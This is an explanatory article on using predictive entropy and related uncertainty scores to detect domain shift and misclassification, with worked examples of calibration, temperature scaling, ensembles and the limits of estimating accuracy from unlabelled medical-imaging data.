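# Predictive entropy on unlabelled data as a signal of domain shift and misclassification

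## A trained classifier, a new domain and no labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs of cells, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers also output a probability for every class, and predictive entropy measures how evenly that probability is spread over the classes for one input. Computing it requires only these probabilities, not the right answer, so it is one of the few things a user can measure on data without labels. Users usually measure it when they run a classifier on data of a different kind from its training data and want to know how far to trust the classifier on that data.

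Take a laboratory that counts white blood cells. It has photographed thousands of cells with its own scanner, experts have labelled each photograph with the type of cell, and a classifier trained on the result sorts new photographs into five types. Another laboratory, which has a different scanner and stains its slides differently, then wants to use the same classifier. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, set up this situation with public data. They trained and checked their classifiers on 10,298 labelled images from one imaging system, then ran them on images from three other sources, one of which used a smartphone and a microscope. The distribution behind the training images is the source domain, and the distribution behind the new images is the target domain. (A distribution here means how often each combination of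 image and correct label turns up.)

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the operator has a trained model, labelled images from the source and unlabelled images from the target. The developers train the model on some of the labelled images and hold back the rest as a validation set. Because the model isn't trained on the validation labels, its accuracy on that set is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further source images. The operator has no comparable labelled set for the target. The paper gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging at a local hospital, where the scanning protocol differs and there may be no expert to annotate the scans.

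Medical imaging models frequently fail when they move between hospitals, scanners or patient populations, according to a survey by Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. The size of the drop in performance is hard to predict. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* reports on a chest X-ray classifier whose performance at a second hospital fell by 9.8% on Fujifilm machines, 18.9% on Carestream machines and 33.5% on GE machines, where it did no better than chance. An operator without labels would have had no accuracy figures for comparing the three machine types.

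### Logits, confidence and entropy

For each input, a neural-network classifier first computes one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4.585, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 98, 1 and 1, which add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

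The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With k classes the confidence cannot be lower than 1/k. Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k classes are equally likely. Three distributions over three classes show the range.

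| Probabilities | Confidence | Terms of the sum | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.366 + 0.366 + 0.366 | 1.10 |

The middle distribution clearly favours one class, yet its entropy is within 7% of the maximum, so entropy values are hard to judge by eye. The maximum also depends on the number of classes, and is 1.61 for five cell types. Entropy is a decreasing function of confidence only when there are two classes. With three, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same confidence as the middle row but an entropy of 0.69. Other scores exist, and some combine several models into an ensemble. When researchers call a classifier "uncertain" about an input, they mean only that a score of this sort is high.

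### How a target domain can differ from the source

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each correct label Y given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. A new scanner is the standard example. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient, on five devices. The five versions show identical tissue and differ only in how each device renders it, for instance in colour.

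Definitions differ on whether a change of scanner is a covariate shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count it as one. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls it acquisition shift instead, because the change is in how the patient's anatomy is turned into an image. The distinction matters if two scanners render different tissue with the same pixels. The right label for those pixels then depends on the scanner, so P(Y|X) changes, which covariate shift rules out.

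Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a disease may look the same in two hospitals but be more common in one. The shift changes the correct class probabilities for an individual input, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes in its definition. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. In a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, a patient with that shadow has a 31% chance of being sick. Where half of patients are sick, the chance is 80%. An output of 0.31 would be right in the first hospital and far too low in the second.

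Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or some employ trainees and others senior radiologists. The same image then tends to get different labels. The images may stay the same, in which case the classifier's outputs do too.

Finally, the target may contain inputs from classes that were not in the classifier's training data, such as a sixth type of white blood cell. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) calls this new-class shift. The softmax function still divides all the probability among the known classes, so every prediction on such an input is wrong, and at best its entropy is high. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from a distribution other than the source,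 because of a new class or for another reason.

The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a light adjustment of the output probabilities can often correct label shift, but only if nothing else has changed, and that methods that make images from different scanners look alike do not correct a change in how common the disease is. Real targets often combine several kinds of shift. Four of the eight datasets assembled in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) combine a change in class frequencies with another change, such as one in scanner, population or location.

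### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n labelled predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its size |B|:

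ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − mean confidence(B)|

The following table works this through for 1,000 invented predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
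| All | 1,000 | 0.851 | 0.783 | | ECE = 0.084 |

This classifier is overconfident in the upper three bins and underconfident in the lowest. Over all predictions, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.068. The ECE is larger, at 0.084, because it uses the absolute value of each gap, so the lowest bin does not offset the others. With a single bin, the ECE for the same predictions would have been 0.068. This dependence on bins is a known weakness, and Roschewitz and colleagues add that the ECE can be sensitive to small test sets.

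On target data the operator can fill in the number of predictions in each bin and their mean confidence. The accuracy column needs labels.

### Ranking right and wrong predictions

Misclassification detection is the task of telling wrong predictions from right ones by an uncertainty score. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) describes it as a matter of how the predictions rank. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC of entropy is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong prediction has higher entropy than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Medical papers often use AUROC (or AUC) to measure how well the predicted probability ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not, as Thiringer and colleagues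 do. A high AUROC in that sense does not directly show whether the classifier's mistakes have high entropy.

A classifier can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. For example, two classifiers could make the same ten predictions in a two-class problem, six right and four wrong. Classifier A has a confidence of 0.99 on each correct prediction and 0.95 on each mistake. The entropies are 0.06 and 0.20 nats, so a threshold between them separates the mistakes from the correct predictions, and the AUROC is 1. But A is badly calibrated. Its mean confidence is 0.974 and its accuracy is 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.37 with all ten predictions in one bin. Classifier B has a confidence of 0.6 on every prediction, so its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten entropies are equal. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a similar example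 of a model that is perfectly calibrated but useless.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, make the same point with a simulation. They drew 10,000 numbers x evenly between 0 and 1 and made each prediction correct with probability x. One model reported x as its confidence. The other reported 0.9 + 0.1x, which squeezes every value into the top tenth of the scale but keeps the order. The ECE was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, which is about the difference between the second model's mean confidence of 0.95 and its accuracy of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.82 for both.

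### What entropy might do on the target

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) spelled out the hope behind measuring entropy on the target before they tested it. They expected accuracy to fall as inputs moved away from the training data. Ideally, they wrote, entropy would rise as accuracy fell, a classifier that was calibrated on the source would stay calibrated on the shifted data, and inputs from unseen classes would get high entropy. If wrong predictions within a dataset were also the uncertain ones, an operator could learn a good deal without labels.

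Standard training does not guarantee any of this, because it fits the model's probabilities to the labelled source images and doesn't use the target images. An unfamiliar input also doesn't have to bring the logits closer together. In a linear classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, doubling every pixel value doubles the logits. If another scanner did this to the image with logits 4.585, 0 and 0 from the example above, they would become 9.17, 0 and 0. Confidence would rise from 0.98 to 0.9998 and entropy would drop from 0.11 to 0.002 nats, though the image would hold no new evidence about the cell. Deep networks are not linear, so this shows only that entropy can fall instead of rise under domain shift. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

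What the operator wants to learn from the number also matters. Suppose a thousand cell images from the old scanner had a mean entropy of 0.15 nats, and a thousand from the new one have a mean of 0.40 (both figures are invented). The operator could ask at least four questions about these figures.

To judge whether the domain has shifted, the operator compares the two collections of entropies and tests whether a difference of 0.25 nats could be due to chance. The test needs no labels, and its result applies to the batch as a whole. Evidence of a shift does not mean that accuracy has fallen. The new laboratory may see more cells of a type that was always hard to classify, in which case the classifier could be doing as well as before on each type.

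To find the wrong predictions, the operator sorts the thousand new images by entropy and sends those with the highest entropy to a haematologist. Only the ranking matters here, so classifier A would work well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that calibration does not matter when the user only needs a cut-off, because the user can choose it on validation data by a practical rule, such as referring 20% of cases.

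The laboratory needs to know what share of the predictions are wrong, perhaps to decide whether to use the classifier at all. One simple estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence over the target images, but it is only as good as the classifier's calibration on the target. This estimate would be 97% for classifier A, whose true accuracy was 60%, but exactly right for classifier B, even though B's confidence is useless for finding mistakes. Unlabelled inputs alone do not determine accuracy, so any estimate also needs an assumption about the shift.

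The operator can recalibrate the model, adjusting its probabilities to bring confidence back into line with accuracy, or update the model itself on the unlabelled target images while it is in use, which is called test-time adaptation. A common form of test-time adaptation changes the model to lower its entropy on those images. Low entropy afterwards is weak evidence that the predictions are right, because the procedure lowers entropy whether or not they are.

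## Choosing and computing an uncertainty score

Entropy is one of several uncertainty scores that an operator can compute from a single forward pass (one run of an input through the network). The table gives the formulas for five common ones. Subscripts in brackets indicate rank from largest to smallest, so z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₂₎ the second largest.

| Score | Formula | Uncertain when | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (12, 11, 10) |
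|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | high | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum probability | p₍₁₎ | low | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-two margin | z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ | low | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum logit | z₍₁₎ | low | 2 | 12 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | high | −2.41 | −12.41 |

The maximum probability is the confidence from the previous section. Some researchers compute the margin between the top two probabilities rather than the top two logits. That probability margin would be 0.42 here.

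The last column adds 10 to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the maximum logit and the energy by 10. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score because they thought the overall level of the logits helps indicate whether an input is familiar. Standard training tends to lower the energy of the training images. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

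How much energy improved on confidence depended on the evaluation metric. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, confidence accepted 51% of the images from six other datasets, and energy accepted 33%. Using energy instead of confidence raised the average AUROC for telling the two groups apart only from 0.909 to 0.919, and slightly lowered it for images of house numbers. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, later found that energy, like entropy and confidence, ranked some errors among the most trustworthy predictions when the data included unknown classes.

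### Where entropy and confidence disagree

Confidence and entropy can rank the same two images differently. For example, if a classifier outputs (0.55, 0.45, 0) for image A and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for image B, A is more uncertain by confidence (0.55 against 0.60), but B is more uncertain by entropy (0.95 nats against 0.69). Entropy is higher for B because the probability is spread over all three classes rather than two. Confidence doesn't reflect this spread because it uses only the highest probability.

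If the probabilities are correct, a haematologist with time to check only one of the two should check A, because its prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong and B's has a 40% chance. Liang and colleagues cite a general result from 1970 by Chow, which assumes that the class probabilities are correct, every error carries a penalty of 1, and every referral to a human carries a fixed, smaller penalty. The best policy is then to refer an input when one minus its highest class probability exceeds the referral penalty. With more than two classes, entropy can therefore be a worse guide to errors than the highest class probability, even when the probabilities are perfect. In practice they are not perfect, so entropy could still do better.

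### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature T, which developers fit on labelled source data to bring confidence closer to accuracy. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it. For logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities at T = 1 are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the entropy is 0.83 nats. At T = 2, they are (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) and the entropy is 1.02 nats. The predicted class stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order.

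The change in temperature T raises the entropy by 0.19 nats, even though the image is the same. A mean entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, and figures from two laboratories can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same T.

With two classes, changing the temperature T never changes how inputs rank by uncertainty. If d is the absolute difference between the two logits, confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). At every temperature, confidence rises and entropy falls as d grows, so both scores rank inputs by d alone.

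With three or more classes, confidence at low temperatures depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, and the gaps to the other classes matter more as the temperature rises. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with three images whose probabilities at T = 1 are (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) for A, (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20) for B and (0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06) for C. The table adds the entropies computed from the same logits.

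| T | Confidence A, B, C | Most to least confident | Entropy A, B, C | Lowest to highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.594, 0.771, 0.575 | B, A, C | 0.70, 0.79, 0.97 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.450, 0.400, 0.380 | A, B, C | 1.11, 1.33, 1.25 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0.328, 0.296, 0.299 | A, C, B | 1.34, 1.38, 1.36 | A, C, B |

Image B has a clear winner and three equal losers, so it does best when only the runner-up matters.

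Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of inputs by maximum probability only when there are two classes, but the literature is inconsistent on this. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports its selective-prediction results both with and without scaling because the order may change.

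The practical effect is usually small at temperatures chosen for calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but hardly changed how well the classifier chose which predictions to withhold. Extreme temperatures can have a larger effect. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), dividing the logits of ten trained networks by about 15 lowered the average AUROC for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones from 0.841 to 0.789.

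Liang and colleagues recommend the top-two logit margin partly because dividing all logits by T divides every margin by T, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if the scaling factor differs between inputs, for example if a new scanner doubles the logits, and therefore the margins, of only some images.

### Ensembles and the two parts of entropy

A classifier can have high entropy for an image because the image is ambiguous, for example a cell halfway between two types. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. Entropy can also be high because the training data did not determine how to classify the image. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that entropy alone cannot separate the two.

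An ensemble gives a way to try. Developers train M networks on the same data from different random starting weights, often five of them, and average their class probabilities. The entropy of the averaged probabilities p̄ then splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The mutual information is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the members. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each member has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The table compares this pair with three others.

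| Member outputs | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Average member entropy is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but its accuracy depends on the members' own probabilities. If every member is overconfident about ambiguous cells, the average will be too low. Mutual information is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. For the pair in the top row, learning which member was right would reduce uncertainty from 0.693 nats to 0.325. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) similarly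 describes mutual information as how far predictions would change if one knew the correct parameters.

In the third row, the two members predict different classes, but both are so unsure that the mutual information is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg report this weakness from earlier work. Other measures compare the members pair by pair. According to the survey, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

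The last row matters most for a new domain. If the correct answer is the second class, both members are wrong in the same way, yet the mutual information is zero. The calculation treats one of the members as the correct model, so it does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. For example, every member may have learned to recognise one type of white blood cell by the purple tint it takes from the first laboratory's stain. If another stain gives that tint to a different cell type, the members may all make the same confident mistake.

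Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied such shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, then showed them zeros, which belong to no group. In some versions, the colour of a training image revealed its group. When this was true of nearly all training images, the members tended to give confident but conflicting answers for the zeros, with mutual information close to its maximum. Without the colours, the evidence that the zeros were unfamiliar was much weaker. When the clue was a single coloured pixel, present in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Since the zeros were equally foreign to the task in every version, high mutual information showed that the members had learned different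 rules.

### Why a network can become certain far from its training data

Besides using an ensemble, one can address overconfidence by changing the network itself, because some architectures become more confident the further an input lies from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

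The argument involves multiplying every pixel value of an image x by a growing number a, which moves the image along a straight line away from the all-black image.

1. Each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are linear functions of the input plus constants.
2. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns. The patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.
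3. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. The line crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region for good.
4. In that region the logit of class k is a·sₖ + cₖ, with a slope sₖ and a constant cₖ that no longer change. The gap between the class with the largest slope and any other class grows in proportion to a.
5. The softmax function turns an ever larger gap into a probability that approaches 1.

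The proof holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Suppose two classes have logits of 0.5a and 0.2a, a gap of 0.3a. The top-class probability rises from 0.57 at a = 1 to 0.95 at a = 10 and 0.998 at a = 20, while entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.19 and then 0.02 nats. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence. At T = 2, the probability reaches 0.998 at a = 40 instead of a = 20.

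Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, whose pixel values have a limited range. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Even when they forced the enlarged noise back into the valid range, each of their four standard networks gave more than 98% of these images a confidence above 95%. These results show that high confidence is not evidence of a familiar input, but they don't predict what will happen in a hospital, because a new scanner's images are much closer to the training data than noise is.

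Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut mean confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, but mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76.

Researchers later tried to make uncertainty grow with distance, and Gillis and Trappenberg review several of the resulting methods. One of them, the last-layer Laplace approximation, keeps the trained network but replaces the final layer's weights with a bell-shaped distribution around them. In the two-class example, suppose the gap of 0.3a has a standard deviation s = 0.5a across the plausible weights (an invented figure). A common approximation divides the gap by √(1 + πs²/8) before computing the probability. Because this divisor also grows with a, the top-class probability levels off at about 0.72 instead of approaching 1. The method does not account for uncertainty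 in the earlier layers, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate it at or below plain confidence for detecting OOD inputs.

Distance-aware models change the earlier layers as well. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains each layer so that distant inputs stay roughly far apart inside the network. Its output layer then assigns more uncertainty to inputs far from the training data. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses the density of training data around an input's internal representation to measure how unfamiliar the input is, and softmax entropy to measure how ambiguous it is. The survey's qualitative ratings place DDU and its close relatives level with full ensembles at OOD detection, and SNGP slightly lower. The survey cautions that results for distance-aware models depend on the architecture and training choices.

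### What each score costs and needs

The table draws mainly on Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison of computational requirements. It includes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same input S times and switches off a random set of units on each run.

| Method | Training | Passes per input | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, maximum probability, top-two margin | None extra | 1 | Class probabilities |
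| Maximum logit, energy | None extra | 1 | Logits |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | S | The network itself |
| Deep ensemble | M networks | M | Every member's probabilities |
| Last-layer Laplace | A fit after training | 1 | The last layer and training data |
| SNGP, DDU | One network with constrained layers | 1 | Control over training |

The top-two logit margin can be computed from probabilities alone because ln(p₍₁₎/p₍₂₎) equals z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎. Rounding can prevent this, for instance if the software reports 1.00 and 0.00. The maximum logit and energy cannot be recovered from probabilities, so an operator who uses a vendor's classifier may be unable to compute them.

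Some ensembles need less compute, but many of these share most of their weights between members, which leaves less room for disagreement. The survey reports that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, behave almost like a single model. Another method uses extra passes to check whether the prediction changes when the image is slightly rotated or blurred. Kalita and Singh found that this took 8 to 15 times the compute and was worse than plain confidence at finding errors on unshifted data.

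None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Liu and colleagues use source data to set a cut-off that accepts most source images. An operator who does the same must set it again after changing the model, the temperature or the set of classes.

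## What unlabelled target data can and cannot determine

A classifier computes predictive entropy from the input alone. The entropy values, however they are summarised, therefore provide no information about the target labels beyond what the classifier and the target inputs already provide.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examined whether unlimited data would be enough to determine target accuracy without target labels. They considered an operator who knows the source distribution of inputs and labels, Pₛ(x, y), and the target distribution of inputs, Pₜ(x), exactly, but not Pₜ(y|x), the probability of each label given a target input. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with what the operator knows. According to their Proposition 1, without further assumptions, target accuracy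 is identifiable if and only if Pₜ(y|x) is.

If only one Pₜ(y|x) is possible, the operator can compute the chance of an error at each input and average it over the target inputs. For the converse, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for Pₜ(y|x), A and B, which differ on some inputs that occur in the target.

1. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever A gives class 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower one.
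2. At each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often if A is true than if B is true. At all other inputs it does equally well under both.
3. Its target error is therefore higher under A than under B.
4. The operator's information is the same in both cases, so any method of estimating accuracy gives the same answer in both, and the answer is wrong in at least one.

Pₜ(y|x) also determines which classifier would be best on the target, so Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best classifier. It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (their Corollary 1).

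### The same rise in entropy with more errors or fewer

An invented example with one binary input illustrates the problem. Let x be 1 if a chest X-ray contains a certain shadow and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if healthy. In the source hospital, half of the patients are sick. The shadow appears in 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The classifier predicts that patients with the shadow are sick and the others are healthy, and its predicted probabilities are correct for the source hospital.

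Of 1,000 source patients, 550 have the shadow and 450 of those are sick, so the classifier's confidence for patients with the shadow is 450/550 = 0.818 and its entropy is 0.474 nats. Of the 450 without the shadow, 400 are healthy, which gives a confidence of 0.889 and an entropy of 0.349 nats. The mean entropy is 0.55 × 0.474 + 0.45 × 0.349 = 0.418 nats. The classifier is wrong about 100 healthy patients with the shadow and 50 sick patients without it, an error rate of 15%.

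In the target hospital, 76% of patients have the shadow, so mean entropy rises to 0.76 × 0.474 + 0.24 × 0.349 = 0.444. The operator can observe this rise without labels, but at least two explanations fit it.

Under covariate shift, the target hospital sees more patients with the shadow, but the shadow means the same as before. The chance of an error remains 0.182 with the shadow and 0.111 without it, so the overall error rate is 0.76 × 0.182 + 0.24 × 0.111 = 16.5%.

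Under label shift, the disease is more common, but sick and healthy patients look as they did before. The classifier therefore still misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. If π is the share of sick patients, the share flagged is 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, so π = 0.8 and the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 12%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
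|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with shadow | 450 | 622 | 720 |
| Healthy, with shadow (error) | 100 | 138 | 40 |
| Sick, no shadow (error) | 50 | 27 | 80 |
| Healthy, no shadow | 400 | 213 | 160 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.418 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Error | 15% | 16.5% | 12% |

The same rise in entropy accompanies more errors in one case and fewer in the other. A larger sample of X-rays would not distinguish the two cases, because the two targets have exactly the same inputs. Using confidence, margin or energy instead would not distinguish them either, because these scores are also functions of x.

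Entropy is misleading under label shift because the classifier's probabilities are out of date. The classifier gives patients with the shadow an 82% probability of being sick, but in the target 95% of them are. The correct target probabilities have a mean entropy of 0.31 nats, which is lower than in the source.

The proof's construction also works on these two targets. Sickness is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift, whether or not the shadow is present, so the construction produces a classifier that labels everyone healthy. Its error would be 80% under label shift and 65% under covariate shift.

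Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with inputs from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, but their claim that covariate shift and label shift lead to different errors for every classifier is too strong. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves, both errors equal the source error. The classifier then makes mistakes equally often in both classes, so changing the class frequencies doesn't change its error under label shift. The curves are also mirror images around the cut-off, so drawing more inputs from one of them doesn't change the average chance of an error under covariate shift. The corollary still holds, as the shadow example shows, but a particular classifier can have the same accuracy under two different versions of Pₜ(y|x).

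### When the labels change and the inputs do not

Concept shift can leave the input distribution unchanged. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking a classifier with a few labelled target examples, and includes a simple case of such a shift. In both source and target, each input is a list of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the source, the first number determines the class, and the classifier has learned this rule perfectly. In the target, each label changes, with probability β, to a random other class, regardless of the input.

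With β = 0.3, accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, but every entropy value stays the same because the inputs have not changed. The mean and histogram are therefore also unchanged, and any test comparing the two sets of entropies would find no difference. Every prediction now has the same 30% chance of being wrong, so ranking predictions by entropy, or by any other score computed from the input, cannot separate the errors from the correct predictions.

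Zhou and colleagues also describe a concept shift whose errors are concentrated in one region. Labels become random when the second number in the list is below a cut-off and are unchanged otherwise. With five classes and a cut-off of 0.1, accuracy is 20% below the cut-off, 100% above it and 92% overall. Someone with some target labels could find the region, but entropy cannot be used to locate it because the classifier's rule depends only on the first number.

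*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that if only P(y|x) changes, no way of combining a fixed error predictor's scores over a batch can detect the change better than chance. Experimental results are consistent with this. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a label-free detector of harmful shift on tabular data. Strong concept shifts lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. Changes in class frequencies barely affected accuracy, yet the detector picked them up wherever they changed the input distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a change of exactly zero in all its label-free measures under pure concept shift.

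### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

An assumption about the shift helps by ruling out some versions of Pₜ(y|x). Covariate shift leaves only one, the source's own, for every input that also occurs in the source. Label shift usually leaves only one too. In both cases the operator can then estimate target error by importance weighting, which means counting each labelled source example more or less heavily according to how common such examples are in the target:

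target error = average over source examples of [Pₜ(x, y) / Pₛ(x, y)] × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right)

The operator cannot compute this ratio directly, since it involves target labels. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and leaves Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x). A source patient with the shadow gets a weight of 0.76/0.55 = 1.38, and one without it gets 0.24/0.45 = 0.53. The 100 errors with the shadow then count as 138 and the 50 without it as 27, which gives 16.5% again.

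Under label shift, P(x|y) cancels instead, and the weight is Pₜ(y)/Pₛ(y). Sick patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and healthy patients get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The 50 missed sick patients then count as 80 and the 100 false alarms as 40, which gives an estimate of 12%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so the operator cannot choose between them by checking the arithmetic.

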